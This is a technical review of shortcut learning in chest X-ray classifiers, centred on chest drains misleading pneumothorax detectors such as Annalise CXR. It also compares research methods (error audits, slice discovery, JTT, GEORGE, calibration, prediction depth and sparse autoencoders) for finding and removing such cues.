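Annalise CXR, made by the Australian company Annalise, checks chest X-rays for 124 findings, including intercostal drains (chest drains). Its developers had therefore labelled drains, the shortcut cue, for training, whereas ChestX-ray14 has no labels for them.

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*, tested whether the product still did worse on patients without drains. They used 2,557 X-ray studies from an Australian radiology practice and MIMIC-CXR, none of which were in the training set. Three chest radiologists labelled each study and could consult the patient's earlier and later images.

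They scored simple pneumothorax separately from tension pneumothorax, in which the trapped air pushes the heart and neighbouring structures towards the other lung. The AUROCs were:

| Test studies | Simple pneumothorax | Tension pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| **All** | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| **No drain** | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| **No air under the skin** | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| **No fractures or removed ribs** | 0.979 | 0.997 |
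| **Patient not upright** | 0.968 | 0.995 |

Seah and colleagues called a subgroup non-inferior if the confidence interval for its difference from the full test set stayed above −0.05. This margin is generous for such a high score, because a fall from 0.981 to 0.931 would more than triple the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order. However, the margin did not affect the result for drains, because the lower limit for simple pneumothorax was −0.002.

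The product therefore seems to detect untreated pneumothoraces well, which matters most for patients. CheXNet, the research model, did not, and *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* again found that it performed poorly on cases without drains.

Annalise paid for the study, and nine of its eleven authors worked there, as employees or on secondment. One of the other two, Oakden-Rayner, had led the original audit of CheXNet. The researchers acknowledge that the test images came from the same population as the training images, so the result might not hold at other hospitals.

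### What the comparison left out

Seah and colleagues compared studies without drains with the whole test set, which also includes those same studies. They did not report a separate AUROC for studies with drains. Their counts nevertheless make it possible to reconstruct the table for simple pneumothorax in the test set:

| | Simple pneumothorax | No simple pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| **Drain** | 101 | 179 |
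| **No drain** | 65 | 2,212 |

A program that only detected drains would have an AUROC of 0.77 on these studies. The test set also holds 244 conflicting examples, including 179 with a drain but no simple pneumothorax. Those 179 could have revealed false alarms caused by drains, but removing every study with a drain removes them too.

The conflict-set AUROC compares the 65 positives without drains with the 179 negatives with drains. The full test set includes these images, but the conflict-set pairs are 2.9% of its total, so they have little effect on the overall score. If the product had ranked every other pair involving a drain correctly, the published scores would be compatible with a conflict-set AUROC of about 0.5. The true value may be far higher, but the high overall score is not evidence of that.

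### False alarms at four American hospitals

In the later *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence model for detection of pneumothorax*, Hillis, Bizzo and colleagues (2022) did examine X-rays with drains. They tested a version of the Annalise product made for triage, which moves urgent X-rays up the radiologist's queue, on cases from four hospitals in the Mass General Brigham network. For each X-ray with a pneumothorax, they took the next X-ray without one from the same machine, so the product could not have used the machine to predict the label.

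The product processed 985 cases. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.979, with a sensitivity of 94.3% and a specificity of 92.0%. Among X-rays with a drain, the specificity was below 50%, so the product wrongly flagged more than half of the patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. The specificity was also below 50% when there was air under the skin or in the middle of the chest, which also often accompanies a pneumothorax.

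This result was based on few conflicting examples, although the contrast with the overall specificity is large. The product raised about 44 false alarms on the 550 negatives, so fewer than 88 of those negatives can have had drains. The AUROC among X-rays with drains was still above 0.90, which suggests that the product also used the lungs, but that a drain raised the scores enough to push many negatives over its fixed cut-off. Ink had a similar effect on the melanoma classifier.

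Hillis and colleagues, three of whom had positions at Annalise, say that the product may use these findings to identify a pneumothorax, or may be responding to one that has resolved. Alternatively, some of the false alarms may have been correct. The original hospital reports described a pneumothorax in 500 of the 1,000 cases first selected, but the study's radiologists found one in only 435 of those analysed. The radiologists had only the X-rays, while the hospital's doctors may also have had CT scans and the patient's history. The cases on which the radiologists and the hospital reports disagreed could easily include patients with drains.

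The product can outline where it detects a pneumothorax, but the version tested lacked this function. Hillis and colleagues propose using the outlines to investigate what the product responds to. Outlines that followed the tube would be strong evidence of a shortcut, while outlines at the edge of the lung would suggest that it had detected leftover air.

Such a false alarm would raise the priority of a patient who already has a drain, possibly above that of someone with an untreated emergency. Missing an untreated pneumothorax would be more serious, but both evaluations suggest that the product seldom misses one.

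### Whether labelling the cue helped

Seah and colleagues attribute the product's good results to its detailed labels. They note that performance dropped most in patients who were not upright, the only one of the four subgroups whose defining feature the developers had not labelled in training. They call this circumstantial evidence and add that a pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient is lying down.

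Labels alone may not remove the shortcut. Even if a network has separate outputs for drains and pneumothorax, using the drain still lowers the loss on the pneumothorax output when the two often occur together in the training data. Training on drain labels may even make the cue easier to use, because the network learns to recognise drains. The false alarms at the American hospitals are consistent with this, although Hillis and colleagues tested a later version of the product on different patients.

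Other features of the training could explain why the network detects untreated cases so well. Hillis and colleagues report that it trained on more than 750,000 X-rays, each labelled by three radiologists, whereas software produced the labels in ChestX-ray14. A collection that large probably also contains many pneumothoraces without drains. To isolate the effect of the drain labels, the company would have to train the same network with and without them and compare the results on all four cells.

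Rueckel and colleagues, who included researchers from the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers, took a different approach and outlined the disease. They credited the outlines with making their final prototype less dependent on drains. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* describes an algorithm whose training data also included manually annotated X-rays of patients lying down, and says these helped reduce its tendency to mistake drains for pneumothorax.

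### Passing an overall benchmark

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared several pneumothorax detectors for triage, including the one that Hillis and colleagues tested. They used a threshold from the agency's benchmarks, an overall AUROC above 0.95. The product met it comfortably, even though its specificity was below 50% in patients with drains. A benchmark for the whole test set can therefore leave a shortcut undetected, especially when few of the negative cases have the cue.

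Reporting sensitivity and specificity with and without each known cue would expose more of these failures, and Hillis and colleagues did this for ten findings. These results would still not show whether the product lacked counterexamples in training or had them and used the shortcut anyway. Annalise's developers could check for counterexamples without reviewing any more X-rays. They have already labelled both drains and pneumothoraces in the training images, so they could count the images that show both, only a drain, only a pneumothorax, or neither.

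## Experiments on finding a shortcut from its counterexamples

Annalise's developers could count drains in their training images because they had already labelled them. Most developers have no labels for the cue their model uses, and often don't know that the cue matters. Researchers have tested several ways to make up for this by using the counterexamples in a dataset. All the models in this section are research models, and most of the experiments concern chest drains.

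Finding a shortcut means learning which cue a model uses. Several well-known methods try to make a model stop using a shortcut without anyone identifying it, so the developer may still not know what the cue was even if the model's score improves.

### When someone already suspects the cue

In an invented set of 1,000 held-out X-rays that all show a pneumothorax, 800 show a chest drain and 200 don't. The model misses the pneumothorax in 10% of the X-rays with a drain and 45% of those without. A developer who suspects that the model relies on drains can label 50 X-rays of each kind and compare how many the model misses. It should miss about five with a drain and 22 or 23 without, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

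Even ten undrained cases would probably be enough. The model would miss four or five of them, whereas if drains made no difference, it would miss four or more only about 1% of the time. The developer might have to look through all 1,000 X-rays to find those ten, but would know what to look for.

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* tried this with a real network. A clinician told a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs its own programs, in this case Claude Opus 4.6) that drains might mislead a pneumothorax classifier. The agent proposed training a drain detector on the NEATX labels. The clinician approved, and the agent used the detector's output to measure and reduce the classifier's reliance on drains:

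| Held-out ChestX-ray14 images | Without the clinician's advice | With it |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of misses that had no drain** | 84% | 32% |
| **Share of false alarms that had a drain** | 40% | 19% |

According to the agent's user guide, 16% of the false alarms would have a drain if drains played no role. The first network's errors were therefore concentrated in both conflicting cells, and held-out images were enough to show this once someone asked about drains.

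To remove the shortcut, the agent balanced the training images across the four combinations of drain and disease. It also penalised the network for keeping information about drains, and blended pairs of training images. The AUROC on X-rays without drains rose from 0.817 to 0.861 on SIIM-ACR and from 0.701 to 0.898 on images from a hospital in Nagoya. The agent made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much the balancing contributed.

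The 16% figure is also relevant to the missing cell in the ChestX-ray14 table. It implies that the agent's detector found drains in about 16% of the negatives, far fewer than Sourget and colleagues' detector did and much closer to the hand count in Munich. Drains would be a much more useful cue if the share were that low.

### Reading through a model's mistakes

A developer can audit a model's errors without first suspecting a particular shortcut. The developer runs the model on held-out images and separates the misses from the false alarms, since a shortcut produces each kind of error on different images. A person then looks through a sample of each and notes anything that appears unusually often. If something does, the next step is to label it in a larger sample, including images the model got right, and compare the error rates with and without it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' radiologist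 noticed the missing drains this way.

The chance of noticing the shortcut depends on the number of counterexamples. The table below continues the invented example. In every row, the model misses 10% of drained cases and 45% of undrained cases. Two of the rows add 50 X-rays that are labelled as showing a pneumothorax but don't show one. The model correctly classifies these as negative, so they count as misses in the audit.

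| Undrained cases among the 1,000 | Mislabelled images added | Drained misses | Undrained misses | All misses | Undrained cases in a sample of 50 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **200** | 0 | 80 | 90 | 170 | 26 |
| **200** | 50 | 80 | 90 | 220 | 20 |
| **10** | 0 | 99 | 4 or 5 | about 104 | 2 |
| **10** | 50 | 99 | 4 or 5 | about 154 | 1 or 2 |

With 200 undrained cases, 53% of the pneumothoraces the model misses have no drain, compared with 13% of those it detects. A radiologist who looked at 50 of each would have a good chance of noticing the difference.

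With ten undrained cases, the model is just as bad at detecting them, but they make up only about 4% of its misses. The reviewer sees two in a sample of 50 misses. If drains made no difference, a sample would contain two or more about 9% of the time, so a reviewer who noticed them would have little reason to investigate. Someone who already suspected drains could have tested that suspicion with the same ten images.

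Label errors make the rare pattern even harder to see. In the last row, about 16 of the 50 reviewed misses are mislabelled, so the reviewer could reasonably conclude that the labels are the problem. Label errors can also look like a shortcut, because healthy lungs usually have no drain. If the reviewer didn't recognise the mislabelled images, about 36% of the misses would seem to be undrained pneumothoraces.

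### Why the model must not have memorised the images

A network that has memorised its training images, including the conflicting examples, no longer makes mistakes on them, so an audit needs held-out images. But a random fifth of the data will contain only about a fifth of the conflicting examples, or about two if there are ten undrained cases in all. A developer can avoid this by dividing the data into five parts and training five networks, each on four of the parts. Each network then makes predictions for the part it did not train on, so every image gets a held-out prediction.

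The other option is to stop training early. Networks often learn the easy cue first and fit the exceptions later, so an early version still gets the exceptions wrong. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) varied the stopping point on Waterbirds between 20 and 100 passes over the data and found that the errors were most useful after 40 to 60. Before that the network had learned too little, and after that it had fitted too many of the exceptions.

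### Slice discovery

Slice discovery automates part of an audit by searching for groups of images, called slices, on which a model does badly. *Slicing Through Bias* applied it to ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. The researchers trained a ResNet-50, a standard network, to detect pneumothorax and took the numbers it computes for each image just before its final layer. They trained one extra layer to compress these to 128 numbers while keeping the information relevant to the prediction.

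They then grouped similar images with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. They clustered images with and without the disease separately, so that misses and false alarms would not end up in the same cluster. They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer (1 or 0). If the classifier gives an image with a pneumothorax a probability of 0.2, the squared difference is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, while at 0.9 it is only 0.01. A person then compared the best and worst clusters to work out how they differed.

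The best and worst clusters differed in how many images had drains. In both collections, the model gave higher scores to images with drains, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. According to one sentence in the paper, the badly classified pneumothoraces had more drains than average and the badly classified negatives had fewer. But a model that scores images with drains higher would tend to do worse on pneumothoraces without drains and negatives with them, so the sentence probably swaps the two groups.

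The clusters helped explain the older finding that chest X-ray models perform differently on men and women even when trained on equal numbers of each. On CheXpert, the difference in AUROC for pneumothorax was statistically significant in the ordinary test set, but not after the researchers adjusted the set so that drains were equally common in both sexes. In that collection, men without a pneumothorax have drains more often than women without one, so a drain shortcut should cause more false alarms for men.

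The researchers then repeated the search for atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, for which they knew of no shortcut. Looking through the best and worst clusters, they noticed the cables of heart monitors (ECG cables). They labelled 100 images from each cluster:

| Images with ECG cables | Best-classified cluster | Worst-classified cluster |
|---|---|---|
| **Atelectasis** | 99% | 50% |
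| **No atelectasis** | 10% | 95% |

This is the pattern we would expect if the model used cables as a shortcut for atelectasis. In the worst clusters alone, the labelled images include about 95 negatives with cables and 50 positives without them. Labelling 400 images was enough because the clusters had already separated the model's successes from its failures.

However, the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers picked the extreme clusters, so the percentages do not describe the whole collection. Cables are also associated with serious illness and bedside X-rays, and the model may have used some other sign of these. Comparing the model's scores before and after painting out the cables would help to show whether it used the cables themselves.

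A person still has to name what the images in a slice have in common. *LADDER* (2024) uses models that connect images with text to help with this. Earlier methods that used such models clustered the images by the image-text model's features, which often gave incoherent groups. *LADDER* starts from the features of the classifier being examined and translates them into the image-text model's terms. On medical images, it did 50% better than the earlier methods at producing slices whose top ten images shared a known attribute. The score depends on attributes the researchers had already listed, so it measures how well the method recovers known cues.

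### JTT: training again on the early mistakes

Liu and colleagues' method, known as JTT after the paper's title, uses an early network's mistakes to remove a shortcut without naming it. The developer trains an ordinary network for a limited time and collects the training images it gets wrong, called the error set. The developer then trains a second network from the beginning, counting each image in the error set λ times:

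loss = λ × (sum of losses on the error set) + (sum of losses on all other images)

If the early network relied on a cue, its mistakes should include many conflicting examples, and the second network has to pay more attention to them. Liu and colleagues report how much more common each group was among the mistakes than in the Waterbirds training set. Combined with the training counts, this gives roughly the following:

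| | Share of the training set | Share of the error set |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird on land (aligned)** | 73% | 1% |
| **Waterbird on water (aligned)** | 22% | 53% |
| **Landbird on water (conflicting)** | 4% | 27% |
| **Waterbird on land (conflicting)** | 1% | 19% |

Conflicting examples make up 5% of the training set and 46% of the error set, so the early mistakes do help reveal the shortcut. But more than half of the mistakes are waterbirds on water, which the shortcut would classify correctly. Liu and colleagues think these mistakes happen because waterbirds are scarce in the data. Someone reading through the error set would see water in four out of five pictures and a waterbird in nearly three out of four, and might take a while to realise that the conflicting examples were the important ones. The same could happen with a rare disease, where many early mistakes would be on patients who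 have it.

Compared with ordinary training, JTT raised accuracy in the worst group from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. A method that uses the group label of every training image reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

However, Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point and λ by checking accuracy in each group on a validation set, which requires labels for the cue. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy was only 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. They acknowledge that a developer must therefore know about the cue. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation images were enough to choose the settings, but a developer who has those labels can use them to measure the shortcut directly.

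### GEORGE: clustering within each class

GEORGE, introduced in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), looks for hidden groups in a network's features instead of its mistakes. The developer trains an ordinary network and reduces its features to one or two numbers per image. Within each class, a Gaussian mixture model then divides the images into clusters. If the network has learned to detect drains, the pneumothoraces may fall into one cluster with drains and another without. The developer finally trains a second network to lower the average loss of whichever cluster currently has the highest:

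loss = the largest, over all clusters, of the average loss within the cluster

GEORGE does not rely on the network's mistakes, so it may still work after the network has memorised its training images, if the network's features keep the groups apart. It improved accuracy in the worst group by up to 22 percentage points over ordinary training, without training on group labels. On CelebA it did much worse than training with the true groups, but it nearly matched that method when the clustering used features from a large pretrained network. GEORGE depends heavily on whether the features separate images with the cue from images without it, and a small group can easily be absorbed into a larger cluster.

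### JTT and GEORGE on medical images

Saab and colleagues compared both methods on the SIIM-ACR chest X-rays, where the cue is a drain. They also used the ISIC skin images in Bissoto and colleagues' trap sets, which exaggerate the training correlations and reverse them in the test. They gave none of the methods any information about the cues. Two further networks learned where the abnormality was, either from a rectangle drawn around it or from an exact outline:

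| Training | Chest X-rays, all test images | Chest X-rays, conflict set | Skin images, trap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 0.909 | 0.455 | 0.359 |
| **JTT** | 0.926 | 0.559 | 0.444 |
| **GEORGE** | 0.920 | 0.634 | 0.514 |
| **Rectangles** | 0.924 | 0.720 | 0.305 |
| **Outlines** | 0.933 | 0.820 | 0.727 |

On the chest X-rays, the AUROC on all test images barely changes from row to row, while the AUROC on the conflict set rises from slightly below chance to 0.820. A developer who looked only at the AUROC on all test images would have little reason to prefer one method to another.

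GEORGE's gain suggests that its clusters partly separated images with and without drains. Saab and colleagues did not report how many undrained pneumothoraces were in each cluster or in JTT's error set, so it is unclear whether someone looking through those groups would have recognised the drain. JTT's gain may also have been smaller because it was tuned without drain labels.

Outlines helped most, as Rueckel and colleagues' experience with their prototypes would suggest. Some of the improvement may have come from the different design of the networks trained with outlines, or from the more varied versions of the training images they used. The comparison between rectangles and outlines is cleaner because those two networks differed only in the shape of the marked area.

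On the skin images, rectangles were worse than ordinary labels. They covered about 50% more of each picture than the outlines did, so they included more of the misleading features. Even exact outlines cannot exclude a cue that lies across the lesion. Hair always overlapped the lesion, gel bubbles overlapped it in about half of the images that had them, and rulers in about a fifth. These cues also affected the outline network most.

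Outlines are expensive. Saab and colleagues estimate that, at $100 an hour, outlining 10,000 abnormalities would cost about $12,200 more than only labelling the images, while drawing rectangles would add $280. Outlining fewer images still helps. With 600 outlined training images, half of them showing a pneumothorax, the conflict-set AUROC was 0.656.

### Correcting the scores when the cue is known

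*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* treats the shortcut as a problem with a network's probabilities. Its training set had 2,307 CheXpert images, in which 75% of the pneumothoraces had drains and 75% of the negatives had none. A quarter of the images therefore contradicted the shortcut. An ordinary network still had an AUROC of 0.995 on test images that fit the shortcut and only 0.23 on those that contradicted it, so the many counterexamples did not stop it from relying on the drain.

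If the two diagnoses were equally common, 75% of the training images with a drain would show a pneumothorax, and 25% of those without a drain would. A network that matches these frequencies starts from odds of pneumothorax of 3 to 1 when an image shows a drain and 1 to 3 when it doesn't. Rescaling the scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups, corrects for this.

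Suppose that a patient with a pneumothorax but no chest drain scores 0.4, and a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax scores 0.6, so the model ranks them in the wrong order. Tripling the first patient's odds raises the score to 0.67, and dividing the second patient's odds by three lowers it to 0.33. This corrects the order without changing the network. The researchers used the same principle but estimated their corrections from validation images instead of assuming exact factors.

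The correction raised the conflict-set AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73, good evidence that the network had learned something about the lungs as well as the drain. The AUROC on aligned images fell from 0.995 to 0.73, as expected if much of the earlier score came from the drain. With MedSigLIP, a large pretrained medical model that the researchers left unchanged, the correction raised the conflict-set AUROC from 0.57 to 0.87.

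The correction cannot find a shortcut, because it requires someone to know the cue and record whether each new patient has it. The test sets were also small. They held 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and disease, so each conflict-set AUROC compares 25 positives with 25 negatives. Sampling error alone gives the 0.73 a range of about 0.6 to 0.87. The paper reports the variation between ten training runs, which is much smaller but does not include the uncertainty from sampling patients. The improvement from 0.23 is too large to be sampling error, but differences of a few hundredths between competing methods mean little.

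### Looking inside the network when counterexamples are missing

The methods so far depend on conflicting examples somewhere in the data. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) instead look for signs that a supposedly hard task is suspiciously easy for the network. They measure an image's prediction depth. At each layer, they find the training images whose features are most similar to the image's and take the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the first layer after which this label no longer changes. A low value means that simple features in the early layers are already enough to determine the prediction.

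The first test of the idea used pairs of pictures stacked one above the other, with the top picture as the cue and the bottom one as the proper feature. Both always indicated the same label, so there were no counterexamples. When the cue was a handwritten digit and the proper feature was a piece of clothing, the network relied on the digit, and its accuracy fell to 51% when the digit was blanked out. But a perfectly correlated cue did no damage if it was harder to learn than the proper feature. When the cue was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which are harder to tell apart than the clothing, accuracy stayed at 99%.

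In a copy of DeGrave and colleagues' Dataset I, which has almost no counterexamples, many COVID-19 images had a very low prediction depth. Heat maps of the early layers highlighted areas outside the lungs. The pattern was less extreme for pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14, but early peaks were visible after a single pass over the training data, and the heat maps highlighted drains and other artefacts. The finished network had an AUROC of 0.94 on pneumothoraces with drains and 0.74 on those without, using the same negatives for both.

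A developer can infer from an early peak that something is easy for the model, but still needs heat maps to suggest what it is. Some real signs of disease are easy too, such as a very large pneumothorax. Murali and colleagues treat an early peak as suspicious when the task is hard for doctors, but they do not give a threshold or report how often a model without a shortcut would produce such a peak.

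Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried to name the cue automatically. They used 1,152 CheXpert images, half with a pneumothorax and a drain and half with neither, so there were no counterexamples with only one of the two. They left a pretrained chest X-ray network unchanged and analysed its output with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the output into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 12,288 features they kept the 120 that best separated the two diagnoses. A language model then described what each feature responded to and scored how likely it was to be a misleading cue.

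In one version, the researchers asked the language model about tubes. In the other, they asked only about cues that are not themselves evidence of pneumothorax. The second version also picked out drains, along with ECG leads, text printed on the image and the black border at the edge. The method uses the language model's medical knowledge to decide which features should not matter. It does not look for disagreements between cue and label, so it can work even when every training image fits the shortcut.

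Removing the shortcut still required conflicting examples. The researchers used 600 more X-rays, 150 for each combination of drain (present or absent) and disease (present or absent), to work out how the network represented the cue. They then penalised the classifier for depending on that cue. With ordinary training, the classifier was right on 33% of the test images in its worst group, compared with 56% when it was trained on balanced data. Several versions of the automatic method did at least as well as training on balanced data.

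The researchers did not use the individual drain labels to estimate the cue, but they needed them to assemble the balanced 600 and to choose settings on the validation set. The test set again had only 25 patients per group, and 56% is poor performance on a yes-or-no question. The result is stronger evidence that the method can find a cue than that it can build a usable classifier.

### Whether the researchers found only what they already knew

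Chest drains were already a well-known shortcut when researchers ran most of these experiments. Someone who clusters X-rays and then checks the clusters for drains may overlook other differences between them. In *Slicing Through Bias*, the best and worst pneumothorax clusters also differed in which other diseases the patients had. The training data of the language model that Fel and colleagues used very likely included text about drains and similar cues, so its answers could have drawn on that text even though the question did not mention drains.

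Two cases count against the objection. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' radiologist noticed the missing drains without having drain labels to check, and the researchers who noticed the ECG cables had not known about them beforehand. In both cases, people were looking at groups of held-out images that contained many conflicting examples. Such discoveries are therefore possible, but two successes don't show how often the methods fail, because developers who look through clusters and notice nothing seldom publish the result.

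A blind test could measure how well reviewers identify a shortcut from its counterexamples. Researchers would train some networks on data with a known shortcut and others on balanced data, then give them to reviewers without saying which were which. The reviewers would name the cue they suspected or say they found none. Varying the number of counterexamples from ten to several hundred would show how many an audit needs. The reviewers' answers for the networks trained on balanced data would show how often they find a convincing explanation for errors that have no common cause.

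Reviewers would still find only cues that people can see. A radiologist looking through misses would be very unlikely to notice whatever let Compton and colleagues' networks identify an archive from a tiny patch of an X-ray. For such cues, a comparison within each hospital is more useful.
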